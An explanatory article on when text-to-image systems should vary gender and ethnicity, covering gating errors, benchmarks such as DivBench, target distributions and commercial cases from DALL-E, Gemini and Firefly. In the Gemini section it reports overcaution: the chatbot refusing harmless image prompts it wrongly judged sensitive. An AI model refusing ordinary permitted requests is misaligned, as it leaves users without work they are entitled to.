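# Applying demographic debiasing only when a text-to-image prompt leaves gender or ethnicity open

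## How image generators choose gender and ethnicity when the prompt does not

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, the prompt. If the prompt mentions a person without specifying their gender, ethnicity or age, the generator still has to show someone with a particular apparent gender, skin colour and age. Generators tend to show the same kind of person over and over. Researchers and companies have responded with diversity interventions, which change the prompt, the model or the sampling process to vary the demographic attributes of the people in the pictures, chiefly gender, ethnicity and age. But some prompts state the person's gender, as in "a male nurse", or imply it, as in "a medieval pope", and varying it then gives a wrong picture. Conditional designs therefore try to intervene only on an open attribute, meaning one that the prompt neither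 states nor implies.

### From prompt to picture

Much of the published work on this problem uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available family of models built on a design by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images that have captions, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy image and the caption. The network's parameters, or weights, change so as to shrink the squared error of the estimate:

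$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the image at noise level $t$ (compressed to save computation), $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, and $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the caption $y$ after a text encoder has turned it into vectors.

Generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure noise, determined by a random seed, and the network removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. The user's prompt takes the place of the training caption. The text encoder turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, and these vectors together form the text embedding, which influences the image through the network's cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes a query $Q$ for every region of the half-finished image and a key $K$ and a value $V$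 for every token, then calculates $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. This formula compares each region with every token, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and gives the region a weighted average of the tokens' values.

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) plots these weights for a picture of a bear and a bird, and the bear's pixels line up with the word "bear". The paper also shows that the picture's structure is in place after the early steps, and that different seeds give drastically different pictures from the same prompt.

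The network has learned which images go with which captions, so "a photo of a CEO" corresponds to a range of possible images, some far more probable than others. The seed determines which one is generated. The generator has to turn the noise into some face, but no step in this sequence picks a gender. If 97 in 100 of the probable images show a man, about 97 in 100 seeds will produce an image of a man.

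### The skewed default

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 images for each of eight professions with the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, a well-studied model, using the template "A photo of a {profession}". It then sorted the images by gender with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. Women made up 3.0% of the CEOs, 8.1% of the doctors and 0.7% of the technicians. Men made up 0.7% of the nurses and 7.8% of the fashion designers. Such figures are usually summarized by the parity gap, the distance between the observed share and a target share, here 0.5. The gap averaged 0.403 over the eight professions, where 0.5 would mean that every profession came out as a single gender.

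Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and is now used mainly as a research baseline, since so many earlier methods have results on it. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 systems, includes it alongside GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, which users of commercial products are more likely to encounter. The 3.0% is therefore weak evidence about today's products. Later models are still skewed, though. Gaintseva and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.381 on SDXL and 0.473 on SANA, which is newer still. SANA's pictures of CEOs, pilots, librarians and technicians showed only one gender per occupation, and all 1,000 of its CEOs appeared middle-aged.

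Commercial systems also have defaults, and two systems can default to opposite genders. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave two of them four prompts with no profession or setting, such as "a person, photorealistic", and generated 400 images per prompt on each system. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women 93.7% of the time, and GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time. A classifier labelled over 96% of the 3,200 faces as white. GPT Image 1.5's gender default also varied between near-synonyms, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone".

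The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they differ between studies. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five wordings per occupation and a different classifier, DeepFace, and found 35% men among nurses, against the 0.7% above. For teachers, EquiSteer reports about 78% women, while Gupta and Brown report a clear majority of men. Wording probably explains only part of these differences, since the share of men in Gupta and Brown's Stable Diffusion 1.5 images varied across the five wordings with an average standard deviation of just 9.6 percentage points. The choice of classifier is therefore a likely cause, although one of the two authors checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. Such disagreement matters less for CEOs, technicians and programmers, where the skew is extreme, than it does for teachers.

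Whether a generator's output is skewed also depends on the target it is compared with. In the US labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use, 31% of chief executives and 87% of nurses are women, so EquiSteer's baseline figures match neither the real workforce nor an even split. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found the same for software developers, whom Stable Diffusion drew as white and male more often than the US statistics would warrant. The two targets call for different corrections. A generator that makes half its nurses male has reached parity, but its share of male nurses is nearly four times that of the workforce. Most methods in this field aim for equal shares, which is a choice about what the pictures should look like.

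The skew comes partly from the training data. In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) found gender stereotypes in 1.83 million occupational images from LAION-5B, the web-scraped collection behind Stable Diffusion; in CLIP, which supplies its text encoder; and in the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces. The output was more skewed than the data for 56% of occupations, about equally skewed for 22% and less skewed for the remaining 22%. Teachers, for example, were close to balanced in the training images but skewed in the output.

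Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, attribute much of the apparent amplification to a mismatch between training captions and test prompts. Captions often state a person's gender, while the prompts in bias tests do not. When the researchers corrected for this mismatch, the amplification shrank drastically. The same captioning habit could skew the results of open prompts in particular. If people write "female CEO" under pictures of women more often than they write "male CEO" under pictures of men, the word "CEO" on its own appears mostly with pictures of men, even in a collection with plenty of women.

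### Where an intervention can act

A developer can change the default at several points between prompt and picture. The earliest is prompt rewriting, in which a program or a language model turns "a doctor" into, say, "a South Asian female doctor" before the text reaches the image model. This needs no access to the model's internals. A later option is to keep the user's words and shift the text embedding. This takes little compute, but Gaintseva and colleagues consider it sensitive to phrasing.

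A developer can also change the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes while it removes noise. EquiSteer does this by adding a steering vector (a direction computed from contrasting prompts such as "a man" and "a woman") to the cross-attention outputs. Fair Diffusion, proposed by Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, also acts during generation. It pushes the noise estimate towards one description and away from another, for example towards "female" and away from "male", and chooses the direction at random for each image. Finally, a developer can retrain the weights to change the default itself, which requires training data, computing time and access to the model.

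### One rule, two prompts

None of these choices determines when to intervene. Suppose a rule steers each image towards a man or a woman at random, whatever the prompt says. Fair Diffusion with equal odds does roughly this, and Gaintseva and colleagues report its effect on two prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For "a photo of a doctor", the share of women rose from 8.1% to 50.2%, almost exactly the target. For "a photo of a male doctor", the share of men fell from 100% to 46%. This is close to the 50% expected if the steering works every time, because the rule steers half the images towards a woman even when the prompt asks for a man.

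The damage was uneven, and the gender more affected differed between models. On that model, "a female doctor" still produced a woman 89% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 2 the pattern was reversed, with 87% of the "male doctor" images showing men but only 57% of the "female doctor" images showing women.

The EquiSteer experiments suggest that a gentler intervention could not fix open prompts while leaving prompts that specify a gender alone. A basic version of the method reduced the average parity gap on open prompts to 0.165, and a stronger version, which first erases any gender signal already present, reduced it to 0.095. But the stronger version also lowered the score for respecting the word "male", where 0.5 is perfect, from 0.379 to 0.230. That score recovered to 0.495 only when the method checked each prompt before intervening.

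Implied attributes are harder to detect because the prompt contains no word like "male". Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Overcorrection* that random steering works for a prompt like "CEO" but not for one like "pope", because the Catholic Church allows only men to be pope. Female popes were among the pictures that led Google to suspend image generation in Gemini in February 2024.

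### The gate and its four outcomes

The gate is the step that determines, separately for each attribute, whether to apply the diversity intervention to a prompt. For "a male nurse", it should allow the intervention for ethnicity and age but not for gender. A later step chooses who appears in the picture, typically by a random draw with equal odds for each value. A gate can be as simple as a list of words, or it can be a measurement on the text embedding or the activations, or a question put to a language model. Each attribute has four possible outcomes, because it is either open or not and the gate either allows the intervention or blocks it.

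| | The attribute is open ("a doctor") | The prompt states or implies it ("a male doctor", "a pope") |
|---|---|---|
| Gate says yes: intervene | Correct: gender varies across images | Over-diversification: some images contradict the prompt |
| Gate says no: leave alone | Under-diversification: the skewed default stays | Correct: the images follow the prompt |

The names for the two errors follow Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues. They are less ambiguous than "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings depend on what the gate detects. EquiSteer's gate detects stated attributes, so Gaintseva and colleagues call it a false positive when the gate wrongly finds one in an open prompt and suppresses the intervention. For a gate that detects open attributes, a false positive would mean wrongly treating a stated attribute as open and applying the intervention.

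A rule that debiases every prompt can only err by over-diversifying, while an unmodified generator can only err by under-diversifying. The rule will get full marks in a study that uses only prompts that leave gender or ethnicity open, so a useful test also needs prompts that already determine them.

If a debiasing method mistakenly treats a specified attribute as open, the share of images that contradict the prompt depends on how many values the attribute has. With two genders and an even draw, about half the images still match the prompt by chance. EquiSteer's experiments on race use five categories, so an even draw mistakenly applied to "a Black doctor" would match the prompt in only one image out of five, provided the steering works.

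Finished images also don't reliably show what the gate did. Even with no intervention, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a man for "a male teacher" only 96% of the time. EquiSteer still drew just 37.5% of its technicians as women. Some of that shortfall may come from the gate wrongly failing to turn steering on, and some from steering too weak to overcome the default, but the share of women alone is not enough to separate the two causes.

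## What it means for a prompt to leave an attribute open

Whether a gate is wrong depends on how "open" is defined. "A doctor" and "a male doctor" are easy cases, but it is harder to decide what a prompt implies about a person. Implications can come from word meanings, church law, historical records and place names, and people disagree about how strong an implication must be before the image has to match it.

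### Underspecification and ambiguity

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, took the term "underspecification" from linguistics and applied it to image generators. They note that any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture has to show. "A monkey cutting a cake" doesn't mention a knife, but the picture needs something to cut with. English also lets a writer mention people without giving their gender, so "a boss addressing workers" fits a boss of any gender. The model then fills in the gender by default, and probably makes the boss look like a man.

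Prompt writers often don't notice what they have left out. "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet" seems complete, but what counts as breakfast or a pet depends on where the writer lives. Even a stated attribute can be vague. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that "dark-skinned" means something different in Japan than in South Africa.

The paper proposes two ways to handle such prompts. "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out" keeps the picture as vague as the text, for instance by drawing a stick figure or turning the boss away from the viewer. "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out" produces a set of images that covers the possible readings, so "a boss" gives many different people. Diversity interventions follow the second approach, but many of them sample one value of the attribute per image, so a user who asks for a single picture sees only one kind of boss. Both approaches require the image to keep whatever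 the text specifies. In the paper's example, if the prompt is "eight tall buildings", a viewer should be able to count eight. Likewise, "a male doctor" should not produce a picture of a woman.

In *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) treat underspecification as one kind of ambiguity, alongside ambiguous syntax ("an elephant and a bird flying") and ambiguous word meaning ("a picture of cricket"). Their example of underspecification is "doctor talking to a nurse", which gives neither person's gender. This grouping hides the fact that someone who types "a doctor" may have no gender in mind, whereas someone who types "cricket" almost certainly means either the insect or the game.

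Mehrabi and colleagues use a language model to ask the user a clarifying question or list possible scenes, then add the user's answer to the prompt. They considered letting the system apply common sense instead, but noted that every reading may be sensible and that the user may want one that isn't. Human raters found that clarified prompts produced more faithful pictures overall. However, all 1,200 prompts in the benchmark are ambiguous by design, including 355 about people of unspecified identity, and the paper largely leaves detecting ambiguity to future work. The method therefore needs a gate that first checks whether the prompt is ambiguous, since without one it might ask for the gender of "a male nurse".

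### DivBench's four classes of prompt

A gate needs examples of both kinds, open and not open. DivBench, the benchmark presented in *Beyond Overcorrection*, supplies 60 short labels: 20 with no assigned attribute, 20 with an assigned gender and 20 with an assigned race. Friedrich and colleagues sort them by the reason for the assignment:

- **No assignment.** "Farmer", "pirate" and "software developer" should produce the full range of people.
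- **Meaning of the word.** An actress is by definition a woman, and so is a gladiatrix.
- **Institutional or historical rule.** Only a baptized man can become pope.
- **Documented group.** Every US president so far has been a man, although no rule requires it.

A dictionary settles what a word means. The rule about popes is set by an institution and could change, but until then anyone can look it up. The presidents are harder to place. All of them have been men, but it takes judgement to say that a picture of an unnamed president must follow that record. The judgement seems right for "a US president in the 1890s" and wrong for "a US president in 2060". Friedrich and colleagues define this class by whether the missing attribute can be "reasonably excluded", so the criterion depends largely on what counts as reasonable.

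Assigning prompts to the first class also takes judgement. US nurses are overwhelmingly women, but most people would call the gender of "a nurse" open, because the word applies equally to men. So a strong tendency isn't enough to imply an attribute, though a record without exceptions is, at least in DivBench. It is unclear from the four classes how to treat a group that is 99% male.

Friedrich and colleagues checked their labels against sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. In their example, a query for everyone who held the title "King of France" returns only men, so they assign "male". Such a query can't show whether a title is restricted to men or just happens to have been held only by men. This doesn't matter for "King of France", since "king" already means a man and the French succession excluded women, but it does matter for presidents, because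 the next election could change the result.

Some of the 60 labels are debatable. DivBench assigns a gender to "witch", although European courts also tried men for witchcraft, and it assigns a race to "olympic medal winner", which is hard to defend. It assigns nothing to "sumo wrestler", even though professional sumo admits only men. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is one of many valid categorizations. Still, a gate loses points when its output differs from a debatable label, and with only 60 labels, a few such cases can affect the score.

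In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) draw a distinction between questions put to language models that also helps with image prompts. Descriptive questions concern the world as it is, such as whether the US military draft applies to women. Normative questions concern the world as it should be. What they call correlation tasks, such as completing "The woman worked as", don't specify which of the two the answer should reflect. "A photo of a CEO" is like a correlation task, because it doesn't indicate whether the user wants a typical chief executive or just any chief executive. Who can become pope is a descriptive question, but whether a picture of a pope must follow that rule is a normative one, which people tend to overlook because the rule itself is so clear.

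Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, doubt that there is a clean line between prompts that call for diverse images and prompts that don't. For example, many people objected when Google's Gemini drew the American Founding Fathers as non-white, yet audiences acclaimed the musical *Hamilton*, which cast people of colour in the same roles. The two cases differ in whether the viewer takes the depiction as a record or as an interpretation, not in the historical facts. A user who asks only for "a Founding Father" could want either.

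However, their own experiment somewhat supports the stricter view. In it, 29 participants used four interfaces to build collages of a human subject. In one interface, a language model rewrote every prompt to give each person a descent and a gender, without checking whether the prompt left them open. Participants tended to reject its changes as inaccurate or inauthentic. Another interface offered unexpected interpretations with reasons taken from Wikipedia, and let the user choose among them. Participants cited diversity as a reason for adding an image 48% of the time with that interface, compared with 28% with automatic rewriting. The study is small, and it tested how well the interfaces encouraged reflection, which isn't what most people want from an image generator. But it suggests that users will accept an unexpected picture more readily if they can see the reason for it and choose it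 themselves.

### Open for one attribute, closed for another

The prompt "a Maasai person" specifies ethnicity but leaves gender open, so labeling the whole prompt as either "specified" or "open" would be wrong for one of the two attributes.

DivBench records only one attribute per label. It lists "maharani" and "sheikha" under race, although both words also mean a woman. It lists "maharaja" under gender, although the paper's disclaimer uses it as an example of a label that means an Indian person. A complete record would include both gender and race for all three words.

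Six prompts show how the answers can differ within a single request. Several of the entries are judgements that another designer might make differently.

| Prompt | Gender | Ethnicity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a farmer" | Open | Open | Adult, otherwise open |
| "a Maasai person" | Open | Stated | Open |
| "a pope" | Implied by church rule: male | No rule, but most popes have been European | No fixed age, but usually old |
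| "a male doctor talking to a nurse" | Doctor: stated. Nurse: open | Open for both | Adults, otherwise open |
| "a person in Kyoto in 1750" | Open | Almost certainly Japanese | Open |
| "a Viking riding a dragon" | Usually male if history governs, open if fantasy does | Scandinavian if history governs, open if fantasy does | Adult, otherwise open |

When a prompt describes two people, the gate has to decide whether each attribute is open for each person separately. In the fourth prompt, "male" applies only to the doctor. If the gate treats gender as open for both people, the intervention may turn the doctor into a woman. If it treats gender as stated for both, the model will probably still draw the nurse as a woman. Some prompts also link the people to each other. "A mother with her newborn" leaves the mother's ethnicity open, but choosing the baby's ethnicity independently would often produce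 an unlikely pair.

The Kyoto prompt specifies an era and a place, but no kind of person. In 1750, Japan's government kept nearly all foreigners out. Dutch traders passed through Kyoto on their way to the shogun's court, so a European face is possible but very rare. A gate that checks only for demographic words would find none and treat ethnicity as open.

The Viking prompt is the least certain of the six. DivBench assigns a race to "viking" on historical grounds, but the dragon in the prompt shows that the user isn't asking for a historical illustration. One designer might decide that only the dragon is fantasy, so the Viking should still look Scandinavian. Another might decide that the dragon means nothing in the image has to be historically accurate. Neither would be misreading the prompt or the history, so this is the kind of case where Mehrabi and colleagues would ask the user.

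### When a setting narrows the choice

Several entries in the table are neither open nor closed. Let $V$ be the set of values that an attribute can take and $S$ the subset that fits the prompt. If $S = V$, the attribute is open. If $S$ contains a single value, the prompt states or implies it. Many historical settings fall between these cases because they rule out some values but leave more than one.

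DivBench, for example, lists "roman legionary" under assigned race and evaluates race with four categories: African, East-Asian, Indian and Western. The Roman army recruited around the Mediterranean, including North Africa, so at least two of the four are plausible. Suppose the plausible set $S$ contains only African and Western. If a yes-or-no gate treats race as open and the generator draws evenly from all four categories, half the legionaries will be East Asian or Indian. If the gate treats race as implied, the model keeps its default and may generate no African legionaries. A gate that returned $S$ would avoid both errors.

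A set still doesn't show how common each value was. An even draw from $S$ would make half the legionaries African, which the evidence may not support. A distribution, with a share for each value, keeps that information as well. *Synthetic History* (2025), an evaluation of how image models depict the past, uses distributions of this kind. For each pair of an activity and a period, the researchers asked GPT-4o for a plausible breakdown by gender and race. They then classified the faces in the generated images and measured how far each group's share fell below or rose above the estimate:

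$$\text{Under}_d = \max(0,\ \hat{P}_d - P_d), \qquad \text{Over}_d = \max(0,\ P_d - \hat{P}_d)$$

Here $P_d$ is the share of group $d$ in the images and $\hat{P}_d$ is its estimated share. Suppose the estimate for cooking in the 18th century is 80% women and the model generates 90% men by default. A gate that either blocks the intervention or allows an even draw can't match this estimate. The share of women is 0.7 too low if the gate blocks the intervention and 0.3 too low if it allows the even draw.

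The default in this example is plausible. FLUX.1, one of the three image models in the study, generated too many men even for cooking and dining, where GPT-4o's estimates were mostly female until the 20th century. For education in the 17th and 18th centuries, however, it generated more women than estimated.

The estimates are much less reliable than the formulas. The researchers could compare them with historical statistics for only three areas (education, agriculture and work), and only for gender and continent, where GPT-4o's average error was 4.64 points. They had no comparable figures for race. A prompt such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century" also names no place, so a single racial breakdown has to either average over the whole world or rest on an unstated choice of region. *Synthetic History* presents its estimates as a rough reference point, not as a standard that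 pictures should meet. A gate that relied on them would give more information than one that only answered yes or no, but its exact figures could be wrong.

### Whether to vary and what to aim for

When a system applies debiasing because a prompt leaves gender or ethnicity open, someone still has to choose how often each group should appear. People can agree that "a nurse" leaves gender open but disagree about whether half the nurses in a set of pictures should be men.

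The decisions about whether to intervene and which distribution to target overlap when the target is a real population. For "a US president in the 1890s", a distribution based on the historical record includes only men, so applying it has the same effect as a gate that blocks the intervention. If the target is an even split, only the gate prevents the intervention from making half of these presidents women.

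The usual target is even shares, which researchers call demographic parity. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues surveyed the field in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) and found that researchers mostly don't justify such targets. Even shares are easy to defend, though, because they need no statistics, work for prompts like "a smiling person", and don't carry today's inequalities into new pictures. The survey also cites studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about who does which job, which is a reason not to repeat the skew.

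But the same studies can support the opposite conclusion, since a set of pictures with equal numbers of male and female nurses also gives a false impression of the profession. Smith and colleagues object that parity ignores base rates and that a generator can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly. What counts as an even split also depends on the categories used. White people make up a quarter of the images with DivBench's four races, but a seventh with the seven in the face classifier that *Synthetic History* uses.

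The main alternative is to match population statistics, which Smith and colleagues call proportional representation. Its advantage is accuracy, and auditors often measure generators against it. In one audit that the survey cites, by Naik and Nushi, only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the US workforce figures. But a generator with this target reproduces whatever inequality the statistics contain. The target also requires a reference population, and the prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify a country. US and global targets would produce very different images of doctors.

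For some prompts, demographic statistics exist but seem unsuitable as a target. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, tested "a person suspected of a crime", for which Stable Diffusion drew mostly darker-skinned people. US arrest records could supply a target, but they partly reflect policing practices, so Nizam and Davis used an even spread across six skin types.

Nizam and Davis argue that no target is neutral, so the user should declare one: even shares, statistics for a chosen country or the world, or a distribution of the user's own. If the user chooses statistics, a language model looks them up. It then writes separate prompts for each group in the target proportions. The system records the target so that anyone can check the pictures against it. The error is $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the observed share of group $i$ and $q_i$ the declared share. For even shares,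 the average error over 30 occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030 on a version of Stable Diffusion. For targets taken from labour statistics, Nizam and Davis could report only the direction of the change, because the statistics count racial groups and the test measures skin tone. The evidence that users get the mix they declare is therefore much stronger for even shares than for real populations.

Letting the user choose the target also has drawbacks. A user can declare a target that excludes a group, and Nizam and Davis don't claim to prevent this. Most users will probably declare nothing, so the developer still has to pick a default. In these experiments, the default was global statistics where the language model could find them and equal shares of each skin tone where it couldn't. A user who has asked for equal shares may also later type "a pope", so the system needs to check whether the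 prompt leaves the attribute open, whichever target the user prefers.

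## Conditional diversity rules in commercial image generators

OpenAI, Google and Adobe have all released image generators meant to show a range of people for some prompts and not for others. None has published full details of the rule that separates the two kinds of prompt. Most of what outsiders know comes from launch announcements, safety documents, one public apology and experiments by users.

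### Words added to DALL-E 2 prompts

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a new technique for DALL-E 2, its image generator, which was then in limited preview. OpenAI applied the technique "at the system level" whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. That wording suggests that OpenAI changed something around the image model rather than the model itself, but it didn't explain the change in the announcement.

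The only figure OpenAI gave came from an internal evaluation, in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was on. OpenAI didn't publish the number of users, the prompts or the two percentages behind the ratio. If the ratio compares percentages, the starting percentage was at most 8.3%, but a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% would both count as twelvefold. The figure also doesn't show how the technique affected prompts that specify gender, such as "a male firefighter".

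Users soon worked out part of the method. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research typed unfinished prompts. DALL-E 2 responded to "a person holding a sign that says" with a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". OpenAI's system had most likely added those words to the end of the prompt, where they became the text of the sign. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt.

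An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts. For a generic person, the system added a race and a gender, with weights based on the world's population. The target was therefore proportional representation of the world's population rather than of the people in a given job. About half of the added genders should have been female for every job, including firefighting, where most workers are men.

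OpenAI's condition that a prompt "does not specify race or gender" could mean one check per attribute or one check for the whole prompt. With "a male nurse", separate checks would add a race and leave the gender alone, while a single check would add either both or neither. OpenAI didn't explain which it meant, or whether "a pope" counted as specifying a gender.

Another of Zhang's prompts suggests that the rule applied fairly broadly. He asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a sign, and got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Hutchinson and colleagues use the stick figure as an example of a picture that can stay as vague as the text, but DALL-E 2's system apparently treated it as a person of unspecified race and gender. Nobody outside the company could check how common such cases were, because OpenAI declined to give New Scientist access for its own tests, and neither the announcement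 nor the spokesperson gave an error rate.

### DALL-E 3 and "ungrounded" prompts

For DALL-E 3, which it launched in October 2023, OpenAI gave the rewriting to ChatGPT, its chatbot. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for the launch, describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The user asks ChatGPT for a picture.
2. ChatGPT, which then ran on the language model GPT-4, writes a more detailed prompt. If the request is vague, it invents details to make the picture more interesting. It also removes the names of public figures and describes branded objects in generic terms.
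3. If the request is "ungrounded", the rewrite also gives the people in it specific attributes, such as a gender and an ethnicity.
4. DALL-E 3 draws a picture from the rewritten prompt. Other filters can block the request or the finished image.

The third step contains the condition for applying debiasing. OpenAI calls a well-specified prompt "grounded" but doesn't define how specific a prompt must be to qualify. The system it launched had no separate detector for open attributes. OpenAI tuned only the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before the user's message, so whether a prompt counted as ungrounded depended on how GPT-4 applied those instructions.

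OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe people more diversely after an early trial in which the people in users' images were mostly white, young and female. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT expands the request "A portrait of a veterinarian" into several more detailed scenes, and the tuned instructions change who appears in them. OpenAI doesn't mention the spokesperson's world-population weights here. It says only that it wanted a broad range of identities, and that the result might not match the makeup of any particular culture or region.

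The company also tried adding a second rewrite, in which another language model revised ChatGPT's prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. The system card gives scores for six combinations:

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (deployed) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Each of these numbers is an aggregate accuracy over several sub-tasks that together represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI warns that the scores are only meaningful relative to each other. A score of 64.0 therefore doesn't mean that the gate was wrong 36% of the time. According to the card, OpenAI's demographic tests check whether the system modifies the prompts it should modify and which races and genders it adds. A single score combining these tasks can't show whether the errors were mostly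 over-diversification or under-diversification.

Tuning the instructions added 3.2 points when there was no second rewrite. A second rewrite added 10.3 to 13.1 points, depending on the model and the instructions. It may have helped more because ChatGPT had to hold a conversation, invent scenery and apply several policies at once, while the second model only had to check a finished prompt. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older model with extra training for this task, did about as well as GPT-4. OpenAI gives no sample size, so the small differences between the two models may be noise.

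OpenAI nevertheless launched DALL-E 3 with the 64.0 configuration, the second lowest of the six, citing trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. A second rewrite requires another language model call before image generation can start, so every user would wait longer, including those whose prompts needed no change. The card describes this as the initial configuration, so OpenAI may have improved it later.

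### What DALL-E 3's rewriting got wrong

OpenAI reports a problem it calls over-grounding, in which the rewrite adds details that the prompt didn't need. In the clearest example, a request about tiny potato kings, one rewritten prompt described only potatoes, but another placed a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. The request had no people in it, so it left no person's gender or ethnicity open. A gate has to check whether a prompt includes people before it checks whether their gender or ethnicity is specified. The "stick figure" prompt had probably exposed a similar weakness in DALL-E 2.

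Even a sensible demographic addition to a user's prompt can change more than the person in the image. OpenAI compares two prompts about an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one calls him Japanese. That word changed the man's ethnicity, as intended, but also the blurred scenery behind him.

Describing one person in a prompt can also change how another person looks. In a prompt about a concert, OpenAI specified a male guitarist's ethnicity and left the female violinist's open. The violinist tended to look Asian when the guitarist was "Asian", but her appearance was unaffected when he was "African". So even if a rule correctly identified whose ethnicity was left open, the picture could still be wrong, because the image model doesn't keep the descriptions separate. The usual remedy is to describe everyone, which adds more detail that the user never asked for.

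Some prompts bypassed the diversity step. OpenAI gives the example of a prompt for two people who work at "The Bank of the People" and hold signs saying "we the people", but doesn't explain why it can bypass the rewriting. Because the prompt doesn't state either person's gender or ethnicity, this is a case of under-diversification.

The card gives no rate for any of these errors. It mentions over-grounding as a difficulty "especially during early iterations", which suggests improvement but doesn't show how much. None of its examples involves a historical group, but outside researchers have tested DALL-E 3 on such groups with a benchmark called DoFaiR.

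### The Gemini suspension

Google's chatbot Gemini began generating images of people at the start of February 2024, using a model called Imagen 2. Google paused the feature on 22 February, and Morris (2024) reported the decision that day in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation the next day. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* gives the same order of events.

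Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, describes how Google had wanted Gemini to handle diversity. Users who ask for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a range of people. Users should get exactly what they ask for when the prompt states an attribute, as in "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or implies one through a particular cultural or historical context.

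Raghavan then admits two faults. The first is that Google's tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The pictures of the American Founding Fathers as Black men are an example of this over-diversification, which the condition for diversifying should have prevented but did not.

It is unclear from his statement whether Gemini had a gate that wrongly classified historical prompts as open or had no check for them at all. The phrase "failed to account for" fits the second reading slightly better. A developer trying to avoid the same mistake would need to improve the gate in the first case and add one in the second.

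The second fault was that Gemini became much more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it had wrongly classified as sensitive. This is a different kind of error from the first, although people often discuss the two together because both affected pictures of white people. A refusal produces no picture in which to vary anyone's gender or ethnicity. A system that refuses to draw "a white veterinarian" may well have detected the stated race correctly and then handled it badly. Even a perfect gate would have left those refusals in place, and removing them would not have corrected the pictures of the Founding Fathers.

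Google didn't publish how often either fault occurred. The pictures that spread online can't be used to estimate the rate, because users shared the failures and had little reason to post an ordinary picture of a dog walker.

The feature came back later that year with a newer image model. Google announced in *New in Gemini* that paying users would get it first, starting in English. 9to5Google quotes the company as crediting technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). No figure accompanies this list to show how often the new version still varied people's demographics when it shouldn't have.

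### Firefly and the user's location

Adobe's image generator, Firefly, uses a similar condition but a different target. Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* explains that debiasing for ethnicity involves setting a distribution of race or skin tone for each region. Firefly then uses the local distribution for "non-specific prompts". Adobe's example of such a prompt is "woman", so it rightly treats a prompt that specifies gender as still non-specific about ethnicity.

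Adobe seems to intervene when the user submits a prompt, not only in training. *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly* (Li, 2024), a slide deck by the manager of Adobe's Firefly evaluation team, lists "increasing variety during prompt inference" and customized strategies for different regions among the measures for deployment.

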